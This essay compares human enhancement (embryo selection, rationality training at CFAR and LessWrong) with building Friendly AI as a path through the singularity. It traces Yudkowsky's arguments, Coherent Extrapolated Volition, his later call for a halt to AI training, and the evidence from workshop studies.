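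A shift of a few points in the average matters most at the extremes. In an ordinary population, about 1.35 people in a thousand score above 145. In a group with the same spread but an average 11.5 points higher, about 12.8 in a thousand do, more than nine times as many. But if only one child in a hundred belongs to this group, the total number of people above 145 rises by about 8 per cent. With a score that predicts 10 per cent of the variance, the increase is about 2 per cent. Parents would therefore have to use the technique very widely to change the supply of exceptional scientists much.

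Shulman and Bostrom think selection could have larger effects if it were repeated over several generations or if eggs and sperm could be made from stem cells. They described the stem-cell technology as progressing rapidly and said it could enable "very large changes" if it worked in humans. Part of the reason, according to *Human enhancement for whom*, is that parents could then choose from thousands of embryos. By the formula, the best of a thousand would gain about 24 points if the score were perfect. Scientists might also make eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos and select again among the offspring, fitting several generations into the time one now takes. Over many rounds the predictions would become less reliable, because researchers would be applying the score to combinations of genes that no living person has.

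### Objections to selection

Choosing an embryo for intelligence raises harder questions than choosing one that will not have a fatal disease. Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so a choice made for IQ may change a child's temperament or health in ways the parents did not intend. A high IQ is also an advantage partly because others have a lower one. If every child gained ten points, it would be no easier to get into a selective university, though all might benefit from better science.

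The word "eugenics" comes up because twentieth-century governments sterilised people they considered unfit. Supporters of enhancement answer that parents would now choose freely. *A not so new eugenics* disputes this answer for the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who judge actions by their consequences but also appear to want individuals to decide for themselves. These commitments conflict when a couple declines a technology that would have better results for the world. Someone who cares only about results has a reason to press the couple to use it, and *A not so new eugenics* concludes that the gap between the new eugenics and the old "is not that large at all".

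This is a stronger objection to enhancement as a route to the singularity than to enhancement as a private choice. A couple who want a clever child can decide alone, but a programme meant to produce enough brilliant scientists to affect humanity's fate would need many couples, and its organisers would be tempted to treat parents and children as means to that end. If participation remained voluntary and costly, rich families would use it most, creating the elite that Vinge's reviewer feared. Public funding would reduce the inequality but would also give governments an interest in which embryos people choose.

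### Whether the children would grow up in time

Genetic selection is slow because children have to grow up. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave mid-2028 as his median date for an automated coder, a system that can take over an AI company's programming. A child born in 2027 would then be about one year old. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The same child would then be about 23, old enough to have finished a first degree but probably not to have led research.

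The forecasts are 22 years apart, but they concern different events. Kokotajlo's coder has to write software, while the Institute's experts estimated when a system would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could accept both dates if they thought automated programming would speed up the rest of research only a little. Neither event is the arrival of superintelligence, which might follow either one quickly or after a long delay.

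If AI progresses from automated programming to superintelligence within a few years of 2028, children selected now will be too young to contribute. Only today's adults could, and the only enhancements likely to reach them in time are tools, training and perhaps drugs or early implants. Engelbart's approach has a clear advantage on this timeline because he expected results from a small group after about a year.

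Even if the singularity came around 2050, embryo selection would have had limited time to contribute to it. The first selected children would be starting their careers, but there would be few of them unless parents had begun to use selection widely in the late 2020s. A second generation, born when the first was 25, would arrive in about 2052. Eggs and sperm made from stem cells could increase the first generation's advantage, but scientists would still have to show that the method was safe, and the children would then need about twenty years to grow up.

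The genetic route could matter much more if superintelligence is at least two generations away, or if people deliberately delay it. The gains from selection could then accumulate as Shulman and Bostrom describe, and enhanced adults could help build the machines. The route could also matter if AI research stalls for decades because the remaining problems are too hard for unenhanced people. The strict causal version would be true only in that last case.

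## Why the Singularity Institute put the machine first

Early in his career, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered working on human enhancement but chose artificial intelligence instead, mainly because he did not expect people to become more than human soon enough to influence the first self-improving AI. He explains this choice in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter he drafted for a book published in 2008. The Singularity Institute likewise hoped to first create Friendly AI, its name for artificial intelligence with a benevolent design, which could then help the rest of humanity grow.

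### What the *Principles* asked of people

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky insisted that the singularity is a technological event. He wrote that something done by pressing a button is technology, while something done by chanting a spell is magic. By this test, a brilliant idea did not qualify, and greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware, "not just a new personal philosophy".

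This principle excludes most of More's methods, such as critical thinking and meditation, as routes to the singularity. It does not exclude human enhancement, because Yudkowsky counted altered neurons and brain-computer interfaces as hardware too. He was strict mainly because he expected the word "singularity" to attract mystics and wanted to keep it free of mysticism, so the principle is more a rule about terminology than an argument that philosophy cannot make people much cleverer.

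The *Principles* treats human growth mainly as something the singularity might bring. Yudkowsky hoped for "endless growth for every human being", in intelligence and strength of personality, though he accepted that it might be unattainable. Nobody had to earn a place in this future, and he thought individual differences in talent or ideology would be far too small to matter to forces on the scale of the singularity. More, by contrast, had written in 1996 that only people who had transformed themselves would be ready for the future. Yudkowsky also refused to call anyone a singularitarian who wanted to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind.

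Yudkowsky did describe one kind of growth that comes earlier. He claimed that when people picture the most intelligent being they can imagine, they begin to reshape themselves in its image. They cannot match it, but they may recognise some of their own reactions as merely human habits and try to remove or counteract them. He gave no evidence for this effect. The exercise might also reinforce people's existing views, since they can easily imagine a superior mind that agrees with them.

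He wanted the singularity to come as fast as possible. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would also mean more deaths, because about 150,000 people die every day. And he thought humanity might be too young to know what it should ultimately aim for. Earlier generations lacked arguments that now seem decisive, so people today probably lack some as well, and a greater intelligence might find them. On this view, it makes little sense to wait until people are wise enough to build the machine, because they need the machine to learn what wisdom requires.

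This reasoning rested partly on his early belief that intelligence brings ethics with it, which he was already qualifying by 2001. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls realising in late 2002 how dangerous his 1997 AI proposals had been. He now considers his work up to 2002 obsolete. He still put the machine first and human growth second, but he needed a different argument for that order.

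### Whether enhanced people could come first

The 2006 chapter begins its comparison with an extreme case. Suppose that someone scans a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrades it until the person is superintelligent. Yudkowsky argued that AI would almost certainly arrive before this did:

1. A faithful simulation of a brain needs much more computing power than the brain itself has, because it must reproduce all the messy biology.
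2. A technology that can scan a whole brain in such detail would already have given researchers years of detailed pictures of neural circuits.
3. To upgrade the scanned mind, they would have to understand how the brain's parts produce intelligence.

By the time anyone could radically enhance a human mind, they would have more than enough computing power, and probably more than enough science, to build an AI from scratch. Yudkowsky compared such enhancement to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would still require the engineer to understand flight.

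This is a good argument about uploading, but it is weaker against other kinds of enhancement. Embryo selection can work without anyone knowing how the genes affect the brain. Farmers have bred larger birds for centuries without knowing any aerodynamics, though the increases in size have been limited.

Yudkowsky also argued that modest enhancement would not achieve much. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would give humanity no ability it does not already have, and it might be easier to find a very gifted person and ask them to work on the problem. He thought the range from the village idiot to Einstein was a small dot on a scale running from amoebas to humans. However, a research field can use many gifted people, and a large increase in their number might help even if none surpassed Einstein.

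He expected biology to be slow for practical reasons as well. Regulators might not allow experiments on people, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. But a machine thinking a million times faster than a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

Yudkowsky was less certain which route was safer. A kind person who becomes more intelligent begins with human moral feelings, which the designers of an AI would have to create somehow. But evolution did not prepare the brain for modification. Even changing the balance of its chemical messengers can bring on schizophrenia, and the risk of insanity grows as a brain moves further from its natural design. An evil augmented person might even be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky added that an AI could have safety margins that evolution never gave the brain. That comparison is somewhat unfair to enhancement,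 since it compares a well-designed AI with a person whose enhancement may have gone wrong. Elsewhere in the chapter, he warns that researchers may build an AI without understanding it deeply and wrongly believe that it will be friendly.

His case for working on AI did not depend on being sure about any of this. If AI is much harder than enhancement, enhanced people will arrive in time, and early work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, waiting for enhanced people could be fatal. He therefore saw only a small range of cases in which delaying work on Friendly AI would help. He said he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a better technique.

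Yudkowsky also considered whether people could prevent dangerous AI by general agreement. If one careless project can destroy the world, it is not enough for most researchers to be careful. He compared such a project to the ace of clubs, which turns up eventually if someone keeps dealing from the pack. Giving up a technology altogether would therefore take unanimous agreement, which he regarded as practically impossible. A project that built a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one would not need that agreement, but it would need money, talent and a solution to an extremely difficult problem.

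### A machine that predicts moral growth

If the machine comes first, its builders will be no wiser than people are now, and they will still have to give it a goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together".

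Yudkowsky explained the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. He decides to take box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose if he were better informed and more mature.

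The other conditions take Fred further from his present self. With another week to think, he might drop a complicated plan for a simple one. In another example, Fred decides to murder a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this belief would grow stronger as he matured. A kinder future Fred would be horrified by the murder, so it is not part of Fred's volition. The last condition requires the machine to predict how people would influence one another as well, because they do not mature alone.

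Yudkowsky named three of the ways such a prediction can go wrong. *Spread* is uncertainty about what a person would want. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He thought the machine should act on strong, clear agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not making everyone eat more of them.

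Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days. He decided they belonged to a later arrangement that humanity might choose, because a starting design with too many built-in compromises would be hard to correct. The starting design was only supposed to find out what people wanted next, which might be quite different.

He wanted the machine to take account of moral growth because a machine with fixed principles would preserve its programmers' mistakes. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations may be equally appalled by something people do today, with his possible examples including keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now", meaning that the machine should discover such a reaction in advance and respond to it.

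The machine thus has to predict correctly what people would think if they had become morally better. This replaces the safety version of the human-growth requirement, under which people themselves have to become better before the machine arrives.

The plan still depends on the programmers' character. Yudkowsky thought they deserved no more say than anyone else, and he tested this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building the machine and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them to go by what all of humanity would want on reflection, rather than trust their present convictions. They would give him the same advice, so he ought to follow it too. But programmers who follow it must be willing to give up the chance to impose their own ideals on the world, so they would have to be good already, like Russell's physiologists. The plan reduces the number of people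 who must be unusually good from nearly everyone to a small team, which is a real advantage, but nobody has explained how to choose the team.

### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

Yudkowsky proposed to begin with the billions of people now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. This partly settles who gets a say before the machine has calculated anything, because even if chimpanzees deserve one, they get it only if humans would agree. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody had to make the decision to leave this to humanity. Infants are also a problem, because he thought nothing in a six-month-old's mind implies that it will become an adult human, and extrapolating that mind alone might lead to something very strange. He wanted everyone else's wishes to help decide what the infant should become.

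Christian Rovner, a correspondent with libertarian views, worried that the majority might use the machine to coerce the minority. Yudkowsky conceded that this could happen. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or ensure that they grew up selfish too. He still refused to write a list of rights into the design, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He also rejected a design that gave each person their own wish. He argued that a collective process could later choose to leave individuals alone, but an individual process could not correct the rules under which individuals affect one another.

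The main safeguard Yudkowsky considered was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He observed that an American from 1800 would find much of the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress, and he thought that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people now. To protect anyone, the judge would have to be willing to reject some outcomes, but rejecting every shocking one would block the moral growth that the machine is supposed to anticipate. Yudkowsky was not sure whether the design would need a judge at all.

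There may also be no agreement to find. More knowledge should settle disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, but two people could know everything about what an animal feels and still disagree about how much its suffering matters. Yudkowsky himself thought there was probably no single moral theory for everyone to discover. He also accepted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, so that the programmers' early choices could decide the outcome. He did not mind this much, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

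If people's wishes proved too chaotic, the machine was supposed to shut down safely. That would avoid a disaster but leave humanity without the protection the Institute wanted the machine to provide. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the machine might need only limited agreement at first. He expected people's wishes to converge most where the need was most obvious, and thought this might be enough for what he called "emergency first aid". Nearly everyone would object to a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, for example. Agreement on that would not settle how the machine should run the world afterwards, though it might not have to.

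### Whether imagined growth can stand in for real growth

Samantha Atkins, who took part in these discussions, put the human-growth objection to Yudkowsky. She called the machine an "alien 'gift' to fix what humanity cannot" and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. He replied that the machine would give people "a breathing space to grow up". He added that the Institute's programmers and donors were human and intended to solve the problem, so humanity would be solving its own problems, though in a rather abstract sense.

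In a mailing-list message of June 2004, Yudkowsky also denied that the collective volition was something external that an independent machine would try to satisfy. If the design worked, starting the machine would be how humanity's extrapolated wishes took effect. But most people would never have heard of the plan, and even if they would have consented, the machine's designers would have made the decision for them.

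Moral growth matters partly because better people make better decisions, and predicting those decisions might bring the same benefit. If Fred would have spared Steve after forty years of reflection, a machine that predicts this can protect Steve today. But the prediction does not make Fred any kinder. If kindness and understanding are good in themselves, as Huxley thought understanding was, a prediction of them lacks that value.

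Yudkowsky seems to have agreed. He did not want the machine to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he thought they should work out their own philosophies. He expected direct voting to take over as people's actual decisions came closer to their extrapolated wishes. He therefore accepted something like the value version of the requirement, but denied that people have to grow before the machine arrives.

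Even as a guide to decisions, the prediction is hard to check. Fred can open the boxes to see whether the machine was right about the diamond, but to check what he would believe after fifty years of learning, he would have to live through them. He might not even understand the answer if the machine told him. Yudkowsky's rules about distance reduce this problem by making the machine more cautious as its predictions move further from people's present views. But the greatest moral advances may also be the hardest for people to understand beforehand, in which case a cautious machine would miss many of them.

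A model of someone's mind that is detailed enough to predict accurately how they would mature might itself be conscious. The growth would then be real, but it would happen to a simulated person, who might suffer during it and whom the machine would presumably delete afterward. Yudkowsky hoped that cruder models would be enough. He worried that forbidding conscious ones could bias the results, and in 2004 he had no solution.

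Atkins also suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one, and might be what most people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky answered that the machine has no standard of "better" or "wiser" except what it finds in people. It can work out which definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, but not which he would choose if he were wiser, because it would first have to know what wisdom is. Much of the plan therefore depends on knowledge and reflection leading people towards something good, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was not certain they would.

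### Safety research or cleverer researchers

Like Wiener, the Institute's researchers also wanted to make a safe outcome more likely by understanding machines better, without changing people. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) recommended speeding up research on AI safety relative to research on AI capability, so that people would know how to build a safe superintelligence before anyone could build an unsafe one.

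The relative speeds of AI research and safety research matter. Suppose that at the present pace it will take twenty years to build a superintelligence and forty to learn how to make one safe. If only safety research goes twice as fast, both will be ready in twenty years. If all research goes twice as fast, the superintelligence will arrive in ten years and the safety knowledge in twenty, which is still too late. General improvements in human intelligence might well speed up all research in this way. It is not easy to speed up safety research alone by other means either, because a better understanding of how an AI system works can help engineers make it more powerful as well as safer.

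In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, posted in 2011 on LessWrong, a website popular with Yudkowsky's readers, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued for reconsidering human enhancement. He quoted Yudkowsky's argument that delaying work on Friendly AI would help in only a small range of cases, and he doubted that the range was so small. He reasoned that there must be a level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seem barely clever enough to build any superintelligence, he argued, and it would be surprising if building a safe one took no more ability. He therefore suggested producing more geniuses first, for instance by embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up.

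If today's best researchers are not intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, nobody can build a superintelligence of either kind. If they are intelligent enough to build a friendly one, people can do so if they try hard enough and have time. The dangerous case is when researchers are intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence but not a friendly one. They can then destroy the world but cannot save it by building a Friendly AI, and their attempts may teach others how to build an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky's claim that early work on Friendly AI would at worst be wasted does not hold in this case.

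Wei Dai did not prove that humanity is in the middle position, but Yudkowsky's own views make it more plausible. In 2004 he wrote that increases in computing power steadily reduce the brilliance needed to wipe out humanity but do not make Friendly AI easier. If so, *U* falls every year while *F* stays the same. However, *F* may not be a level of intelligence. Ordinary researchers might solve the problem with enough time or better organisation, or the missing ability might be sound philosophical judgement, which a high IQ does not guarantee.

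### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky eventually moved towards a plan much like Wei Dai's. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI systems. He wanted governments to track the specialised chips that such training requires and to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They wanted an international halt and regarded making people more intelligent as a promising way to use the time gained.

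He still thinks that machines can outpace people, that one unfriendly superintelligence would be enough to end humanity, and that enhancement will not arrive in time if AI research simply continues. In 2006 he saw this last premise as a reason to work on AI, but he now sees it as a reason to stop AI research, because only a halt would give enhanced people time to appear.

Yudkowsky has become less optimistic about what unenhanced researchers can achieve. In 2006 he thought one project might solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly system. By 2025 he no longer expected researchers to solve it in time, partly because companies train enormous systems on data instead of designing each part, and so can produce abilities they do not understand. He had described something like this in 2006 as one path to catastrophe, and it became the industry's normal method.

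He also became more willing to try to halt AI development. In the *Principles* he had opposed banning even nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short war across the whole planet. He argued that a ban would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of one technology would spread to the others. He compared steering the future by suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. Training a leading AI system now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a few researchers with ordinary computers. This makes a halt less hopeless than it looked in 2006, at least while training remains so expensive.

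Yudkowsky's earlier objections are still among the main replies to his later position. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a similar argument by the blogger Scott Alexander, that efforts to slow AI might mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies and leave the outcome to more reckless developers elsewhere. Yudkowsky can answer that he wants everyone to halt, rather than relying on careful developers to hold back voluntarily. But he once thought such a unanimous strategy practically impossible, and he would have to show that governments can enforce it for long enough.

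The halt might have to last a long time, since children selected as embryos would have to grow up before they could start on the problem. Drugs or brain implants for adults could work sooner, but Yudkowsky's 2006 warnings about insanity and misuse apply especially to them. A halt would also need some way to hold the enhanced people to the agreement. Someone who thinks present researchers can make AI safe step by step will see little reason to accept these difficulties.

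Delay would also let people die whom a superintelligence might have saved, as Yudkowsky stressed in 2000. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 1.4 billion people would die during a twenty-five-year halt. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a halt that completely removed the risk of superintelligence killing everyone would be expected to save more lives than were lost during it if that risk were above about 17 per cent. The threshold is higher if the halt would probably fail, and much lower if the lives of future generations count. Yudkowsky puts the risk far above 17 per cent, so he still supports a halt, though he considers the deaths during it terrible.

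## Rationality training as preparation for superintelligence

The Singularity Institute hoped to build a machine with the necessary wisdom, but people would have to design it, and Yudkowsky feared that they would misjudge it. He and others around the Institute therefore spent years teaching people to reason better, even though they expected machines to eventually outthink everyone.

### Why a machine-first theory needed better thinkers

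Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mistake with the first superintelligence might be impossible to undo, so its builders have to judge whether it is safe before anyone has seen one.
2. People make predictable errors of judgement, called cognitive biases, and experience cannot correct these errors in a case that has never happened before.
3. Persuading more people that AI is dangerous does not remove the errors.
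4. Training can reduce them.

So anyone who wants AI to be safe should train the people who work on it. The bias called anchoring, for example, pulls a person's estimate towards a number they have just heard, so someone who has just read a famous researcher's date for superintelligence may choose a date too close to it. The first three steps are fairly plausible, and experiments can test the fourth, which is a claim about teaching.

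Yudkowsky began by writing essays for the group blog Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum, he and Hanson were its main contributors when it started in November 2006. In March 2009 he used his essays there to found LessWrong, "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Its members distinguish epistemic rationality (having accurate beliefs) from instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). Someone can be good at one and bad at the other, and most of the later disputes are about which of them the training improved.

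The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had its first staff by 2012, turned the essays' ideas into four-day workshops. *The Happiness Code* (Kahn, 2016) describes three dozen people, mostly programmers in their twenties, at a lesson in "comfort-zone expansion" in a rented house near San Francisco. The instructor told them that people think they behave in certain ways because of who they are, but that "experience can edit identity", an idea that would fit in More's Extropian principles.

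CFAR at first presented itself as neutral between causes. In December 2016 its co-founder Anna Salamon announced a narrower mission in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016). She wrote that work on AI safety was limited more by "our collective epistemology", or how well people form beliefs together, than by the number of people who endorsed the cause. She had looked for an extremely competent group that already had the problem under control and found none. CFAR would therefore train AI researchers and students, members of the effective altruism movement who were choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works.

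### Techniques that people can try

One CFAR technique is to set a timer for five minutes and spend all five trying to solve a problem. It is meant for problems that people notice but leave alone because they assume they cannot solve them. A person who tries it may find they have never spent five minutes on something that has bothered them for years.

Another technique is to plan for obstacles. Someone who wants to run every morning asks what is most likely to stop them and decides exactly what to do if it happens, for example "if it is raining at seven, I will exercise indoors". Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention. With the plan made, the person doesn't have to decide at seven, when they would rather stay in bed.

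People can also practise judging how sure they ought to be. They write down predictions with probabilities, wait, and score the results. The Brier score for a single prediction is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Salamon called CFAR's approach "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", because she wanted to make people more accurate instead of spreading a message.

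A reader named Jonah objected in the comments on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that this score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose that an event happens after four people gave it probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001. The first two people's scores differ by 0.11. The last two people's scores differ by only 0.02, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000. Jonah preferred a logarithmic score, −ln *p* when the event happens, which puts the first two 0.22 apart and the last two 9.2 apart. The difference matters for disasters, because a society might prepare for a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe and reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million one.

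However, people cannot use a scoring rule to practise on the question CFAR cared about most, which was whether the first superintelligence would be safe. They can check hundreds of predictions about the weather or their own work, but this question has one answer, which might come too late to learn from. The training helps with it only if good judgement carries over from the questions that people can check.

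### What changed a year after a workshop

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015), who worked for CFAR, compared the survey answers participants gave shortly before a workshop with those they gave about a year later. Of 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 took the second, and their average age was about 27. Of the survey's 24 outcome measures, 13 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

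The effect size *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. If *d* is 0.3, the average participant has moved from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
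| satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | yes |
| how often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | yes |
| conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| belief in one's ability to meet challenges | 0.16 | yes |
| a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | no |
| income | 0.05 | no |
| hours worked | −0.10 | no |

These improvements are modest, though participants would probably be glad of them. But Keys himself trusts the top two rows least. The workshop taught people that they should plan for obstacles and that emotions should help them, so they knew better which answers were considered good the second time. Income and working hours did not change, and the workshop had less obviously taught people what to say about those. However, a year is a short time for a young person's income to respond.

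The study provides the least evidence about biases. Keys tested four kinds of error, and gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could improve by remembering it. For three of the four, the participants as a whole showed no significant bias in the first place. The test for the fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they cannot tell, but the answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

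Before the workshop, 34 per cent of one half of the participants answered correctly, and afterwards 43 per cent of the other half did. The workshop may have produced a useful improvement, but with about 60 people in each half, the difference could easily be luck. A study would need roughly 450 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The participants were also unusually good at the puzzle before the workshop, since only 14 per cent of people in the original research got it right.

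Keys had no control group because he thought it would be too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. He tried to rule out other explanations instead. Happiness and emotional stability don't normally rise during people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. People who waited fifteen months for the second survey had improved no more than people who waited six, so the gains probably didn't come from steady improvement over time. When CFAR pursued the missing participants from two workshops until 88 per cent had replied, the average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

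Those checks deal well with missing replies and slow growth, but less well with people who sign up at a low point in their lives. Such people often feel better within months without any workshop and then level off, which would produce the same pattern. Keys asked five CFAR staff members whether people tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their answers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, slightly towards a high point, but all five stressed that they were guessing.

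A small randomised trial that CFAR ran in 2012 had found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could meet challenges, and the larger study found both again. This makes it more likely that the workshops caused those two changes. But Keys warned that the trial measured many outcomes in a small sample, which makes false positives more likely. A control group that stays at home also doesn't solve the problem of participants learning which answers sound good. To address this, he was surveying two friends of each participant before the workshop and about a year later.

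Even a perfect version of this study would not have tested the argument about AI, because Keys measured whether participants' lives went better. He says that CFAR also wanted to improve people's beliefs and their effect on the world, but that the study did not focus on either. A happier, better organised researcher may get more done, but will not necessarily notice that a safety argument is wrong.

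### Alexander's doubts

The doubts began long before the study, with *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* by Scott Alexander, a regular contributor to LessWrong. The mirror site GreaterWrong dates the essay to 9 April 2009, when LessWrong was about a month old. Alexander accepted that ordinary good sense is enormously useful, but doubted that studying biases and probability theory on top of it made intelligent, scientifically literate people much more successful. When another member asked for examples of benefits, only a handful of people answered, and few of their examples were practical. Alexander had gained clarity of mind, but almost nothing in money, status or achievement.

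He gave several reasons. Most people struggle to do what they have already decided to do, so better decisions help them little. People who reason wildly about politics often become careful when their own money is at stake. Skill does not always come from theory, since nobody becomes a good pool player by studying calculus. He also noted that Alfred Korzybski's followers had studied clear thinking for decades without producing an unusual number of geniuses. Korzybski invented General Semantics, the system that More recommended to Extropians in 1996.

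Alexander guessed, without data, that the correlation between this kind of training and success was about 0.1, which would mean that training accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in success between people. He suggested that readers collect data by counting their conscious decisions for a week and noting how often the techniques might have changed one. When he tried this, he found that he made few conscious decisions, seldom applied the techniques to them, and did not always follow the results.

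One commenter replied that intelligent people make predictably foolish choices in many parts of life, such as trying to persuade others by explaining what they themselves want. Another answered that a short reminder would fix this as well as a long course. A third observed that if winning a lottery were the only way to get very rich, everyone very rich would have bought a ticket against the odds. The lack of famous rationalists is therefore only weak evidence that rationality does not help, because rationality may mainly protect people from large mistakes.

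badger (2009), in *Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great*, accepted most of Alexander's criticism but thought he was judging the subject too early. Mathematics and physics grew by alternating between theory and practical problems, and rationality had hardly reached the problems yet. By badger's estimate it was at the level of a junior high school course. The sensible test was whether someone could one day reach the equivalent of a doctorate in it by the age of 25 or 30.

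In a comment on badger's post, Yudkowsky wondered whether people might need to read the material at 15 and grow up with it. If so, he thought, he might start to see "master rationalists coming out of the woodwork" in five years. A reader who was 15 in 2009 is now about 32, so enough time has passed to apply badger's test to that group too. Some of them have probably done impressive things, but that would not show that the essays caused their success, because clever teenagers are more likely to read long essays about reasoning.

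### Friedman's dojo

Patri Friedman (2010) complained more harshly in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* that LessWrong was probably making its readers less effective. He thought the hardest part of achieving a goal is directing one's attention to the dull tasks that matter. He argued that a blog full of clever short posts trains people to do the opposite while letting them feel that they are improving themselves. He compared this to buying a couch to get fit because one can watch sport on it.

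According to research he cited, people need effortful practice at a skill to become expert in it, often under a coach, and usually don't enjoy the practice. So he wanted a "rationality dojo", where people would meet in person, practise specific skills, and pay a professional to teach them. He suggested learning from fitness groups and from communities that taught men to pick up women, because both had spread practical skills quickly.

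A commenter called pjeby, quoting the essayist and investor Paul Graham in support, objected that very productive people nearly always say they love their work, so Friedman was wrong to treat work as something people must force themselves to do. Friedman answered that Graham also tells people to turn off the internet, and that loving one's work is different from persuading oneself that a pleasant distraction is work. Both could be right, since a violinist may love music and still need discipline to practise scales.

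CFAR's workshops had much of what Friedman asked for, including exercises, instructors and a group meeting in person. The gains that Keys reports in planning, motivation and finishing projects are also the kind Friedman wanted. They support his case slightly, but four days is very little practice by the standards of the research he cited.

Friedman admitted that his plan carried a danger of "cultism". He recommended using intense experiences to loosen people's habits, and he thought people would progress fastest by living with others who shared their goals, because they would want status within the group. The same desire can make people's beliefs less accurate by leading them to agree with whoever has the most status. After Salamon's announcement in 2016, one reader called for a leader whom many in the community would sacrifice for. Another replied that anyone who felt that way should first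 fix the problem in themselves. One comment proves little about a community, but the second reader's worry is serious for any group that tries to change how its members think.

### Whether a cause spoils the training

Some of CFAR's supporters disliked the new mission because they feared it would bias the teaching. One early participant, a lawyer who worked on homelessness, argued in the comments on Salamon's follow-up, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, that staff who all believed in AI risk would be tempted to discover and teach only methods that supported that belief. He added that bad techniques might survive for years because nobody can easily check whether they have made AI less dangerous, whereas someone working on global warming can check the temperature.

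In the post, Salamon had already promised to give students all the information they would want, including information that CFAR thought misleading, and to use no method that would stop working if students understood it. She also admitted that she had "goofed" with two colleagues who joined in 2012 to build an organisation without a particular cause. In a discussion that Zolayvar (2016) started on another website, she tried to express the mission as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and said that she had not yet found a clear way to put it. The phrase sounds contradictory but makes sense if safety depends on accurate judgement, because a teacher who pushes students towards a conclusion damages that judgement. However, a teacher with a strong opinion may push students without noticing.

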